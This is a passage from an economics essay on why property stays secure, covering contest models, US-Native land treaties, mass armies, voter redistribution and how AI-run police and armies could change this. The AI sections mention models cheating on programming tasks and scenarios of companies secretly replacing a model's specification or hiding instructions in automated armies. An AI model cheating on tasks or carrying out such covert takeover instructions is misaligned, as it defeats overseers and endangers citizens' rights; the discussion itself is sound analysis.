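Langtry compares this with China after 1978. The Communist Party broke up collective farms, let villages set up businesses, gave owners more security and built infrastructure, all without extending voting rights. The comparison is reasonable on motive, since the party wanted growth. But the model assumes that the elite can never take back a right once granted, and China's leaders could have collectivised the farms again. The model explains how one believable promise can make others unnecessary, but not why anyone believes the first one.

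### Protection from the state or from each other

In *Unbundling Institutions* (2005), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson tried to find out whether enforcing private contracts or protecting owners from the state matters more for prosperity. They measured how well courts enforced contracts partly by the amount of formal procedure needed to collect on an unpaid cheque. They measured protection from the state by constraints on the executive and ratings of expropriation risk.

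Rich countries can afford better courts, so simply comparing countries wouldn't show whether better courts had made them richer. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore studied former European colonies and used only the differences in courts and government that colonial history could explain. Former British colonies inherited simpler court procedures than former French or Spanish ones. Colonisers had more often set up governments with real limits on their power where disease had killed fewer early European settlers, or where fewer people had lived before colonisation.

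On these estimates, protection against the state had a large effect on income, investment and financial development. Contract enforcement affected only the form of finance, such as how much firms relied on stock markets. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that people can work around courts that enforce contracts badly, but not around a government that seizes property. A trader who can't sue may deal only with relatives or demand payment in advance, but neither precaution will stop a minister from seizing the shop.

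That explanation is plausible, but the estimates assume that early settlers' deaths affected modern incomes only through institutions. Glaeser and colleagues objected that settlers who survived also brought their education. Ogilvie and Carus deny that the two kinds of protection are separable. They have a point, because governments can take property through what looks like a private dispute. For example, a minister can influence a judge to award a businessman his rival's factory, and a survey would not record this as a breach of contract law.

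### When nobody carries out the ruling

A court's judgment protects an owner only if other people act on it. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the American steel industry, to prevent a strike during the Korean War. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and Truman gave the mills back the same day. The court had no force to use against Truman, who commanded the army, but he could expect officials, Congress and much of the public to side with the court.

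The Cherokee had won a case in the same court in 1832, when it ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia kept giving the land to white settlers by lottery, President Jackson did nothing to stop it, and federal troops drove most of the Cherokee out in 1838. The steel companies, which also won in court, kept their property because officials obeyed the ruling.

Officials face much the same problem as the two groups in Weingast's game, since refusing an order is safer when others refuse too. It may take time for officials to come to expect this of each other. Knutsen found that democracies protect property better than dictatorships on average. Both Knutsen and Clague and colleagues found that old democracies protect it better than young ones.

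Owners are also safer because seizing property on a large scale takes many people. A government that wants to seize a million homes needs thousands of clerks, bailiffs and police officers, any of whom can refuse, warn the owners or work slowly. Their reluctance is an informal safeguard, and it disappears if machines do the work.

### AI systems as police and officials

If AI systems were responsible for freezing bank accounts, changing land registers and guarding buildings, the security of people's property would depend on which orders the systems refused. *On Owning Galaxies*, which predicts that human property titles will lapse once AI systems have more force, started an argument about this in 2026.

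Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, argued that property could survive, as one possibility among several. He accepted that people would keep nothing if AI were misaligned. But AI companies now train their models to follow a specification, a document describing how a model should behave. OpenAI publishes one. Alexander expects companies to keep using specifications to instruct AIs to serve their users, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board, much as a company might instruct a good remote worker.

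He also thinks AI will go from remote worker to superintelligence too quickly for anyone to replace this approach. Governments would then ask law-abiding AIs for advice on getting through the transition safely, and the existing economy, including money and shares, could carry on. The people in charge would mostly be rich and would not want to change that.

Several replies doubted that the training would hold. One pointed out that models still cheat on programming tasks, which suggests they haven't absorbed the specification and won't follow it in unfamiliar situations. Alexander answered that he wasn't calling today's models fully aligned. He argued that if people survive, some alignment method will have worked, and he saw no reason to think this one less likely to work than the others. That is fair, but his argument then assumes that alignment, the hardest problem, has been solved.

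Another critic noted that OpenAI's specification tells models not to act as enforcers of the law. An AI could follow that rule, never steal anything, and still do nothing while someone took an owner's house. To protect owners as police do, AI systems would need instructions to act against other people, and mistakes in those instructions would be more dangerous than mistakes in instructions not to steal.

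The other dispute was over who could change the specification. Alexander argued that a chief executive who wanted AIs loyal only to himself would have to replace his alignment team with people who were very capable and willing to betray everyone else. The new team would then have to retrain the important models, probably over months, without anyone telling the government. Alexander thought this about as likely as a hospital's chief executive getting the staff to poison patients he disliked.

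His critics replied that the whole company might cooperate against everyone outside it. They also suggested that a coup could consist of steps that each look harmless. For example, a company might train its AI to obey whichever version of the specification carries the company's digital signature, and whoever held the signing key could then replace the specification at the last moment.

Alexander's safeguards resemble those that North and Weingast credit with restraining England's government, since a change needs the consent of several parties with reasons to object. But an executive could get round the alignment team by finding a way to alter the models without its consent, much as Charles I got round Parliament by finding money that didn't need its approval. So Alexander's case is weak if outsiders have to take the company's word for what a model was trained to do, and much stronger if they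 can check.

AI systems that obey the law would also leave owners exposed to changes in it. If the other states amended the Constitution to take everything from Alaskans, a perfectly law-abiding AI would carry out the seizure more reliably than human officials would. The officials who enforced the 1938 order requiring Jewish Germans to register their property considered it lawful.

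## How the balance of force protects owners

Owners can sometimes keep their property without help from the law, because taking it by force would not be worthwhile. Someone who would probably win a fight over a farm may still do better to buy it, tax it or leave it alone, since fighting uses up resources and might fail.

### What a fight is worth

Economists model such fights as contests, in which each side puts in effort to win a prize. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* gives battles, lawsuits, election campaigns and sibling rivalries as examples. In a common version, covered in Luis Corchón's survey *The theory of contests*, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

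Suppose an attacker and an owner fight over an asset worth *V* to each of them. The attacker puts in *a* units of effort at a cost of *c* each, and the owner puts in *b* units at a cost of *d* each. The attacker's chance of winning is *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), so on average the attacker nets

*pV* − *ca*

The attacker keeps adding effort until a little more would raise the expected winnings by only as much as it costs, which happens when

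*Vb*/(*a* + *b*)² = *c*

Multiplying both sides by *a* shows that the attacker spends *ca* = *p*(1 − *p*)*V*. Subtracting this from *pV* leaves the attacker with

*V* · *p*²

By the same steps, the owner also spends *p*(1 − *p*)*V* and nets *V*(1 − *p*)². Both sides spend the same amount, so *ca* = *db* and the attacker's chance of winning is *d*/(*c* + *d*).

With equal costs, *p* is 1/2 and each side nets 25% of the asset's value. The fighting uses up the other half. If the attacker's costs are one ninth of the owner's, *p* is 9/10 and the attacker nets 81%. The table gives the results for an asset worth 100.

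| Attacker's cost of force, relative to the owner's | Attacker's chance of winning | Attacker nets | Owner nets | Most the attacker would pay to avoid a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 44 | 11 | 56 |
| 1/4 | 80% | 64 | 4 | 36 |
| 1/9 | 90% | 81 | 1 | 19 |
| 1/99 | 99% | 98 | 0.01 | 2 |

In every row, both sides would prefer a sale at some price to a fight. Equally strong sides could agree on any price between 25 and 75. When the attacker's costs are a ninth of the owner's, the range is 1 to 19. So a stronger attacker still has a reason to buy, but may pay very little.

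An attacker in this model always gains on average if force is the only cost, but with other costs, an attacker with an even chance of winning can expect to lose. If raising an army and alarming the neighbours costs a fixed 30, an attacker with the same costs of force as the owner loses 5 on average, while one with a ninth of the owner's costs still gains 51. Rulers also risk their tax revenue. Leaving aside the fixed cost, a ruler who already collects tax worth 40 from the asset would do worse by fighting an equal for it, and would gain only if his costs of force were below about 58% of the owner's.

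The results depend on the ratio of the two sides' costs, so they don't change if weapons become cheaper for everyone. They also depend on how effort turns into victory. *Success in contests* discusses another standard model, in which whoever makes the greater effort always wins. Two equals then spend so much that neither gains anything on average. But the owner would spend at most 100, and an attacker with a ninth of the owner's costs can match that effort for about 11, for a net gain of about 89. Compared with the table, this model makes fighting an equal less attractive and fighting a weak owner more attractive.

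Hirshleifer objects that the share-of-effort model can't produce peace, because a side that makes no effort loses if the other makes any. If the chance of winning instead depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, a side that makes no effort still has some chance of winning, and both sides may choose not to fight.

### Buying land and fighting for it in the United States

The United States acquired land from Native American nations for about a century, sometimes by treaty and sometimes by war. These dealings were between nations, so the claim about stable states doesn't cover them, but they show how a buyer behaves as it grows stronger.

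*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney 1994) explained the choice between fighting and negotiating by comparing their costs. Early on, fighting was expensive. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that a war on behalf of a few settlers who had intruded on Native land would cost other Americans "a thousand times their value in taxes". He preferred to send troops against the settlers.

In each decade from 1790 to 1840, treaties between the United States and Native nations far outnumbered battles, according to Anderson and McChesney's counts, as summarized in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and in 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with Native nations. By then the United States had ratified about 370. Wooster, in *Military-Indian Conflict*, puts the army's battles and skirmishes with Native Americans at more than 1,500 by the end of the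 century.

Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to a standing army. Settlers who had to fight for land themselves, or with a local militia, bore most of the cost. An army let them pass the cost to taxpayers. If some land was worth 100 to settlers and a war for it cost 120, they would not have fought at their own expense. If they paid only a tenth of the cost, they would have gained 88 from a war that left the country 20 worse off. Officers gained too, since wars brought promotions and larger budgets.

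The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains that negotiation also became harder as the frontier moved west. Eastern nations farmed land that their neighbours recognised as theirs, but Plains nations followed the bison, so it was less clear who could sell a given piece of land.

Accounts of the theory give different dates for the arrival of the standing army. Reason dates it to the Mexican War of the 1840s, and Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* to the end of the Civil War in 1865. P. J. Hill describes an army that was in place after the Mexican War and grew during the Civil War. But the country had kept a small regular army since its early years, so the theory is really about the army's size.

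A larger army can't explain all the violence. History News Network's *False Premises in a False Narrative Built on False Evidence* points out that militias and settlers were violent too. For example, the soldiers who massacred Cheyenne and Arapaho people at Sand Creek in 1864 were Colorado volunteers. The US settler population also grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, which raised the demand for land and changed the balance of force whatever the army did.

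Counting treaties as peaceful trade is a more serious problem. In the 1795 Treaty of Greenville, Native nations gave up most of what is now Ohio, a year after an American army defeated them at Fallen Timbers. The count also includes a treaty that most Cherokee rejected but the government used to justify removing them.

*Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) models settlers who can use violence before offering to buy Native land. Violence here includes threats and settlement that drives away game animals or spreads disease. The settlers first choose how much violence to use, and the Native group chooses how much to resist. The settlers then make an offer, and war follows if the group refuses. In the model, settlers use violence to lower the price they pay. If outside supporters make resistance easier, settlers use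 less violence and pay more.

*The elasticity of force* (Wood 1992), a master's thesis, had already tested part of this idea on treaties and concluded that the government used its military superiority to pay less for Native land.

American law let only the government buy land from Native nations, so they couldn't seek a better offer, and the government had no reason to pay much more than they could expect to get by fighting. The table above suggests that this amount could fall from 25% of the land's value, if the two sides were equal, to 1%, if the government's costs of fighting were a ninth of theirs. A sale at 1% of the value is expropriation of the other 99%. The ability to fight back protected Native owners, but that protection shrank long before the government stopped making treaties with them.

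### Soldiers who own something

A ruler who wants to take property from a large part of the population needs soldiers and police, and usually has to recruit them from that population. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) observes that even dictators rely on supporters who can abandon or overthrow them.

The chance of a mutiny can deter a ruler who would easily win a fight against the owners. Suppose he would gain 81 from a seizure if his troops obeyed, but would lose his office, which is worth 200 to him, if they mutinied. He gains on average only if he is more than about 71% sure they will obey (200/281).

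In March 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on crowds in Petrograd mutinied, and the tsar abdicated within days. Most of the soldiers were peasants. Over the following months, peasants seized landlords' estates across Russia, often with the help of deserters. So an army of peasants protected peasants' property well but did very little to protect their landlords'.

Rulers can get round the problem by recruiting outsiders. When Stalin's government forced peasants into collective farms, it sent about 25,000 industrial workers from the towns to help. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy has recruited police from Pakistan and other countries and kept most Shia citizens out of its security forces, although Shia are probably the majority of citizens.

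An armed majority can also demand other people's property without a revolution. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared taxes in twenty countries over two centuries and found that governments raised taxes on the rich most sharply around wars fought with mass armies. The top American income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, though the 77% applied only to income above $1 million.

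Scheve and Stasavage think voters and politicians accepted these taxes as compensation. If the state conscripted poor men to fight while the rich stayed home and profited from the war, fairness required it to "conscript" wealth as well. The cost of big wars doesn't by itself explain why governments raised so much of the money from the rich, when they could have relied more on taxes on bread, beer and tobacco.

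These were ordinary taxes, not expropriation, and the American top rate had fallen back to 25% by 1925. Still, the taxes suggest that mass armies protected most people's property while making the property of the rich less secure. If rulers stopped needing mass armies, the rich might face fewer demands and everyone else might lose some protection.

Rulers have had less need for mass armies for decades. Scheve, Stasavage and Massimiliano Onorato trace the rise of mass armies to railways, which could move and feed them, and their decline to weapons that strike precisely from a distance. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither government started taking its citizens' homes afterwards. Losing this one protection was evidently not enough to put most owners' property at risk, at least while the voters, taxpayers and police were all still people.

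### Forces that don't need anyone's consent

Automated forces could remove the need for willing soldiers and police. AI systems would then hold power that could endanger owners, whether the systems acted on their own or obeyed a person's orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly discuss obedient systems. A dictator could build an army and police force of fully obedient drones and robots, and keep them loyal by storing a copy of a loyal model and regularly replacing the working systems with fresh copies. The ruler in the earlier example would then easily reach the 71% confidence needed.

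Some people would still have to build and maintain the machines, but far fewer. Suppose each person involved in planning a seizure has an independent 1% chance of warning the public. Among a thousand soldiers, someone would almost certainly do so, but among fifty engineers there is about a 61% chance that no one would.

Automation could also lower the cost of seizing property relative to the cost of defending it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that one insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar, and say that a swarm currently costs much less to build and operate than to defend against. In the contest model, this lower relative cost moves an attacker down the table.

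Owners could have drones too, and if both sides' costs fell equally, owners would be no worse off. That seems unlikely when one side has the chip factories, the data centres and the best models. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many people. They also suggest that countries could agree to limits on their automated armies and build those limits into the machines, so that each country could check the others' machines. Such limits could also protect owners if they stopped the machines from acting against the country's own citizens.

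A small group could take over an automated army by hiding instructions in its software, without having to persuade any soldiers. A company with the most advanced technology might also build a new army.

### Title deeds and superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to argue that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, thinks it is a mistake to expect human property titles to bind such an AI. When Trammell and Patel predicted how people would divide wealth after machines took over all work, he compared this assumption to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

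Yudkowsky is right that a superintelligence might neither respect nor enforce a title deed. But his objection doesn't settle whether taking the property would be worthwhile, which is all that matters to the AI in Thompson's model.

Even a weak owner can make an attack more costly. An attacker whose costs are a ninth of the owner's spends 9% of the asset's value on the fight, and would pay up to 19% for a peaceful transfer instead. Owners can raise that amount by threatening to destroy the asset. If they could destroy 60% of it before losing it, the same attacker would net about 32% of its original value by fighting, down from 81%, and would pay up to 68% for a peaceful transfer.

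This protection has limits. Soviet peasants slaughtered much of their livestock, and the government took their farms anyway. If an AI's costs were a hundredth or a thousandth of people's, it would gain almost nothing by bargaining.

The AI might depend on helpers, as rulers depend on soldiers. Thompson cites the economist Joshua Gans, who argued in 2018 that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips might decide not to seize every resource, because it would have to give the job to other AIs that it might not be able to control. This would protect owners only until the AI learned to build helpers it could trust, and it might already be able to trust exact copies of itself.

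Rival AIs could provide stronger protection. If a rival as strong as the attacker backed the owners, the attacker would net 25 instead of 81. A rival that didn't care about the owners might still back them to keep the attacker from growing stronger. But the two AIs might do better by robbing people together. With the odds in the last row of the table, they would net 98 between them, or 49 each.

Rival great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, and none of them invaded until 1914. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals too, but they kept the balance among themselves by dividing up Poland, and by 1795 they had taken all of it. Each of Belgium's guarantors wanted to keep the country out of the others' hands, while Poland's neighbours could all gain by taking a share. People would be in Poland's position if AIs could easily agree on how to divide people's property.

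Rival AIs that successfully protected their territory and resources from each other would not necessarily protect anyone's title to a house there. An AI that kept others out of its region could still take from the owners inside it. Thompson suggests that it might bind itself to a fixed tax or a cap on what it takes, so that people would produce more. But for people to believe the promise, the AI would need a means of enforcement that it couldn't later switch off.

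### Enforcement that travels with the settlers

*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes built-in enforcement for people and AIs settling other star systems, where later punishment is nearly useless. News of a theft could take millions of years to reach anyone able to respond. If punishment came 2 million years after the offence, even an offender who discounted the future by only a millionth a year would give it about 14% of its full weight. Distant neighbours might also prefer to strengthen their own defences than to spend resources on a war on someone else's behalf.

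Forethought therefore wants to prevent violations, using an idea from a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI able to overpower anyone in the colony the probe founds. The name comes from Robert Nozick's minimal state, which only protects people and property. Each nightwatchman would monitor heavy industry and any new superintelligences in its star system, and would let no probe leave without a copy of itself. It would stop colonists from seizing other people's property, destroying the universe or causing suffering on an enormous scale, but would otherwise let them govern themselves as they liked.

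It could also enforce contracts between distant strangers. Suppose someone on Earth and someone in the Andromeda galaxy each promise to use some of their resources as the other wishes. Either could cheat for 2 million years before the other found out. If both agreed to let their local nightwatchmen check and enforce the deal, they could trade without trusting each other.

Forethought lists serious drawbacks. A bad set of rules could last indefinitely, but making the rules easier to change would also make them easier to abuse. Surveillance would have to be extensive, possibly covering every large factory in a star system. And all the nightwatchmen could share the same bug.

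Using several designs would reduce the risk of losing everything at once but increase the risk that at least one design fails. If each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, using a single design everywhere leaves a 1% chance that all protection fails together. With a hundred designs, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. For property, a hundred designs are probably better, especially if a star system is easier to defend than to attack, because a failure would expose owners in only some star systems. For weapons that could destroy the universe, a single very well-tested design looks safer because even one failure anywhere would be unacceptable.

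The nightwatchman would have more power over owners than any government has ever had. Nobody in the colony could resist it, so only its instructions would keep it from taking everything. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow rules. It expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems with provably limited powers, but thinks no current government should have this kind of surveillance.

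Even a perfectly reliable nightwatchman would protect only what its rules counted as property, so it could leave owners like the Tee-Hit-Tons with nothing.

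## Why voters have not taken the property of the rich

Where everyone can vote, a poor majority could take the property of the rich without an army, by passing a law. In the nineteenth century, people on both the right and the left expected this. The historian and politician Thomas Macaulay told the House of Commons in 1842 that civilisation rested on secure property and that universal suffrage would destroy both. Karl Marx wrote in 1852 that universal suffrage would put the working class in power in England.

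Shapiro (2002), in *Why the poor don't soak the rich*, concludes that the prediction has proved false. He finds no systematic link between democracy and redistribution from rich to poor, or between extensions of the vote and episodes of redistribution. American states let more people vote during the nineteenth century, but inequality stayed fairly steady and began to fall only in the 1930s. It rose sharply from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, even though Congress had protected Black Americans' right to vote in 1965 and a constitutional amendment had given eighteen-year-olds the vote in 1971.

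Inequality is an indirect measure of what voters did, because it might have risen even faster without their influence. The record on property itself is clearer, because no long-established democracy in western Europe or North America took most of its rich citizens' property after introducing universal suffrage.

### How much a poorer voter would want to take

Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, explain why a selfish majority might tax the rich but stop well short of taking everything. If an election is only about the tax rate, no rate can beat the one preferred by the median voter, who earns more than half of the voters and less than the other half. A few very high incomes pull up the average, so the median voter earns less than average and can gain from a tax whose revenue everyone shares equally.

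Suppose the average income is 100 and the median voter earns 60. As in the example of Olson's autocrat, a tax at rate *t* raises 100*t*(1 − *t*) per person, because people work and invest less as it rises. To keep the sum simple, let all of that loss come out of the revenue, so that the median voter still earns 60 before tax. The voter ends up with

60(1 − *t*) + 100*t*(1 − *t*)

The voter ends up with the most, 64, at a tax of 20%. At 40% the voter is back to 60, and at 100% has nothing. In general, a voter who earns a fraction *m* of the average prefers a tax rate of (1 − *m*)/2.

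The median American household earns roughly 70% of the average, which gives a rate of 15%. Wealth is much more unequal than income. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, the median household owned about $193,000 and the average was about $1.06 million, so *m* is only 0.18 and the same formula gives 41%. Voters should therefore want to tax wealth more heavily than income. They should most favor a one-time levy that everyone trusts will never be repeated, since it would barely discourage future work or saving. Dividing all household wealth equally would give the median household about $870,000 more than it has now.

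The model has also done badly in tests on ordinary taxes and spending. It predicts that more unequal places will have bigger governments, but Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017), in *Inequality and the Size of Government*, note that the data often contradict this. Gouveia and Masia (1998), in *Does the Median Voter Model Explain the Size of Government?*, found little support for the model in American states between 1979 and 1991. States are a hard test, though, because rich residents can avoid high taxes by moving to another state.

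### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-off 5% tax on the wealth of the state's billionaires. It was close to the kind of tax that should most tempt a selfish majority. Almost no voter would have had to pay it, and the health workers' union behind it expected it to raise $100 billion, about $2,500 for each person in the state.

Voters rejected California's wealth tax by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to a count reported six days after the election (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans the state from taxing people's financial assets. The legislature can't override the ban, but voters can repeal it. The union plans to try again in 2028.

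The same voters indefinitely extended a higher tax on individual incomes above $371,000, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Washington's voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million, and Colorado's adopted an 8.4% rate on income above the same level. So voters taxed the incomes of the rich but, in California, refused to tax their wealth, which is the opposite of what the calculation above predicts.

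A swing of under three percentage points would have reversed the Californian result, but even if Proposition 40 had passed, the state's billionaires would have kept 95% of their wealth. Swiss voters have rejected taxes on the rich by much wider margins. About 87% voted against a one-off levy on large fortunes in 1922, and about 78% voted against a 50% tax on inheritances above 50 million francs in 2025.

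### Reasons for a majority to hold back

Poor voters may disagree about something they care about more than money. Roemer (1998), in *Why the poor do not expropriate the rich*, imagines a Labour party representing the poor and a Christian Democratic party representing the rich, in a country where taxes don't reduce output. If tax is the only issue, Labour proposes a rate of 100%. As religion becomes more important to voters, Labour's proposed rate can fall, possibly to zero, even if most voters would still prefer 100%.

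For example, suppose 60 of 100 voters are poor, but 20 of them are devout and will vote Christian Democrat whatever the tax rate. That leaves Labour with 40 votes, so it needs at least 11 more from secular rich voters, who will support it only if it keeps taxes low. Roemer's result also depends on how religious views and incomes are correlated, because a second issue helps the rich only if it makes the parties compete for voters who dislike high taxes.

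Religion, race and language have divided poor voters in many countries, which probably helps explain why some countries redistribute more than others. But Roemer's argument is about parties, which offer voters several policies at once. In a referendum on a single tax, devout poor people can vote for the tax without helping a secular party into office, yet Californian and Swiss voters rejected such taxes.

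Owners of modest property may fear that a levy on billionaires will reach them later. Proposition 42 would appeal to them because it protects a retired teacher's shares as well as a billionaire's. But wide ownership can't be the whole explanation, because every British adult could vote from 1928, and most British households didn't own their homes until around 1970. In between, voters elected Labour governments that raised the top rate of tax on estates at death to 80% and nationalised the coal mines and railways, though they paid the owners.

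Even someone who owns nothing may worry that a seizure will drive away investment or future tax revenue. California relies heavily on income tax from rich residents, and opponents of Proposition 40 warned that billionaires would leave. At a 4% discount rate, $100 billion now is worth the same as $4 billion a year for ever, so the state would have lost money if departures cost it more than that each year. The measure tried to stop billionaires escaping the tax by applying it to those who lived in California at the start of 2026, although the California Budget & Policy Center expected a court challenge. It couldn't stop them leaving to avoid another levy, which the union's plan for 2028 suggests they would have been right to expect.

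The rich can also pay to influence the vote. Hwang reports that billionaires spent $378 million to defeat Proposition 40 and that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. The tax would have cost billionaires $100 billion, so their spending was worthwhile if it reduced the measure's chance of passing by as little as 0.4 percentage points. Campaigns over the income taxes in Washington and Colorado cost far less, and both taxes passed. This is consistent with money having decided the Californian vote, but California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, and the state's teachers' union also opposed the measure, and nobody can separate the effect of their opposition from that of the advertisements.

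Some voters may oppose high taxes because they expect to earn more later. More than half of voters can correctly expect to earn above the average. For example, if 60 people in 100 can expect to earn 110 on average and the other 40 can expect 85, the average is 100. Those 60 might vote against a lasting income tax even if most of them earn below the average today. But hardly any Californian can realistically hope to become a billionaire, so this reason explains little about Proposition 40.

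Beliefs about fairness could explain more. Someone may not want to take a fortune they think an entrepreneur earned, but be happy to tax a war profiteer. The theory assumes that people know how their wealth compares with everyone else's, and that they measure themselves against the rich when they think about what is fair. Shapiro doubts both assumptions and suspects that many poor voters never make the comparison.

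The fear of losing future revenue seems to me the most widely applicable of these reasons, since it doesn't require voters to own property, belong to a church or admire the rich. It limits how much voters take, but they have still taken a great deal through ordinary taxes. Rich democracies now spend about a fifth of national income on pensions, health care and other social benefits, compared with almost nothing in 1900. Much of that money comes from the middle class and goes back to it, but some goes from richer people to poorer ones.

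### The vote as a believable promise

The rich may have accepted those transfers because they feared a revolution. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) describes a country in which a rich elite governs and the poor can revolt. A revolution disrupts the economy for a time, and the poor lose less from this during a slump because their incomes are already low.

Suppose a revolution would give each poor person an extra 5 a year for ever, worth 100 at a discount rate of 5%. In normal times the disruption would cost each of them 120, so they don't revolt. In a slump it would cost only 20, so a revolution would leave each of them 80 better off. A revolution would take everything from the elite, so it would rather pay each poor person slightly more than 4 a year for ever, which is worth more than 80. But the poor know that the elite can stop paying as soon as the slump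 ends, and the elite may not be able to afford to pay each of them 80 at once.

Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because they can set taxes themselves in later years. The elite keeps its property and pays the taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson think the threat of unrest was a large part of why Britain, France, Germany and Sweden became democracies.

The rich may later try to take the vote back. Suppose a coup would cost each rich person 200 and permanently free them from redistributive taxes. At the same discount rate, the coup pays if those taxes would take more than 10 a year from each of them. Voters could promise to keep taxes below that, but the rich may not believe voters will keep the promise once the danger of a coup has passed. Taxes are likely to be higher where inequality is greater, so very unequal countries may move back and forth between democracy and dictatorship. In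 Argentina, universal male suffrage took effect in 1912, the army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and democracy returned each time.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that democracies redistribute more than dictatorships, which Shapiro disputes. They point to evidence that democracies have higher wages, and to coups that reversed redistribution. In Argentina, workers' share of national income rose quickly between 1946 and 1949 and fell under the dictatorship that followed. They can also explain why researchers find no simple link between inequality and redistribution, since the most unequal countries often lose the democracy that would redistribute. This explanation makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory fits both high and low redistribution in an unequal country.

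It doesn't fit every case. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, although nobody expected them to start a revolution. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) gave Venezuela as an example of a secure democracy that was unlikely to adopt populist policies. Hugo Chávez had become president that February, and his government later took over hundreds of companies.

Still, if the theory is even partly right, the rich have kept their property partly by accepting taxes and transfers. Otto von Bismarck introduced sickness insurance and old-age pensions in Germany in the 1880s, and he was open about doing so partly to draw workers away from socialism. Owners who resist all redistribution may therefore make their property less safe.

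### If AI does the work

If AI systems came to do most of the work, including that of police and officials, whoever controlled the state would no longer need most people. People's property would then be at risk, even if the AI systems owned nothing and disobeyed no one.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states have served their citizens partly because they depended on them. Governments needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, so they had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections in giving citizens control over the state. If AI produced most tax revenue and replaced most soldiers and officials, governments would lose less by ignoring voters or reducing their rights. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to tell them which laws to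 pass and what existing laws meant.

This would undermine both sides of the bargain in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Automated police might predict and stop a revolt, and the elite would then have no reason to offer the poor anything. A coup would also cost less, because machines wouldn't go on strike. If it cost each rich person 20 instead of 200, it would be worthwhile once redistributive taxes took more than 1 a year from each of them, rather than more than 10.

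Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and sharing the money, could make citizens weaker still. Citizens would depend on the government's payments, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. It could threaten to withhold the payments, and they would have no taxes or labour to withhold in return.

Their main evidence from the present is rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or other resources and so need less from their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for a tax on the use of AI models, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are rich and give many citizens subsidies and public jobs. Their citizens have little political power, but most of them keep their property. But even members of the Saudi elite can lose theirs.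 In 2017 the government detained princes and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel, accused them of corruption, and later said it had recovered more than $100 billion in settlements.

Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. That suggests political rights can last when a state receives a large income from natural resources. But the Norwegian state still needs its people's work and taxes, so its example can't show what would happen to a state that needed neither.

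Jan Kulveit also argues that groups which lost all their economic power have rarely, if ever, kept their political power, and gives Europe's aristocracy as an example. British history supports him. Landowners' incomes fell from the 1870s as cheap grain arrived from abroad, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws. Yet Parliament taxed their estates heavily at death rather than seizing them, and some of the same families are still among the country's largest landowners. The law continued to protect them after they lost power over it, perhaps because the same rules protected millions of other owners. Their land also still earned an income, so they never lost all their economic power.

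*How to Count AIs* (2026) assumes that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and could use it to ban AI from critical sectors or require companies to obtain licences. These powers would be enough if governments continued to obey election results, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would.

The critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* has a better reply, at least for some people. Even if nobody earned wages, the owners of capital would still have income, and the people who formally controlled governments and AI companies would have good reason to keep that control. The critique therefore argues that power is more likely to concentrate in a small group than to pass from everyone to AI. It estimates that, provided people have learned to align AI, the loss of power by all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe from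 misaligned AI. This is little comfort to a household with a house and a pension, which would be outside the small group. The rich few could take everyone else's property, the reverse of the old fear that a poor majority would take the property of the rich.

Pensioners are the usual example of people who keep their property without being useful to the state. Most do no paid work, and many receive more from the government than they pay in tax. They couldn't win a fight against the young, but they keep their homes, savings and votes. So people can keep their rights after they stop doing the work that helped to win them, although today's workers have reason to protect pensioners' rights because they have old parents and expect to grow old themselves.

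*Position* argues that governments should tax AI now, before they lose their reason to look after citizens. An early law could become harder to repeal as habits and organisations form around it. But a government that later stopped needing its citizens could still keep the revenue for itself, as the elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model could stop paying the poor once the slump was over.

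## Which explanation fits the cases where property was taken

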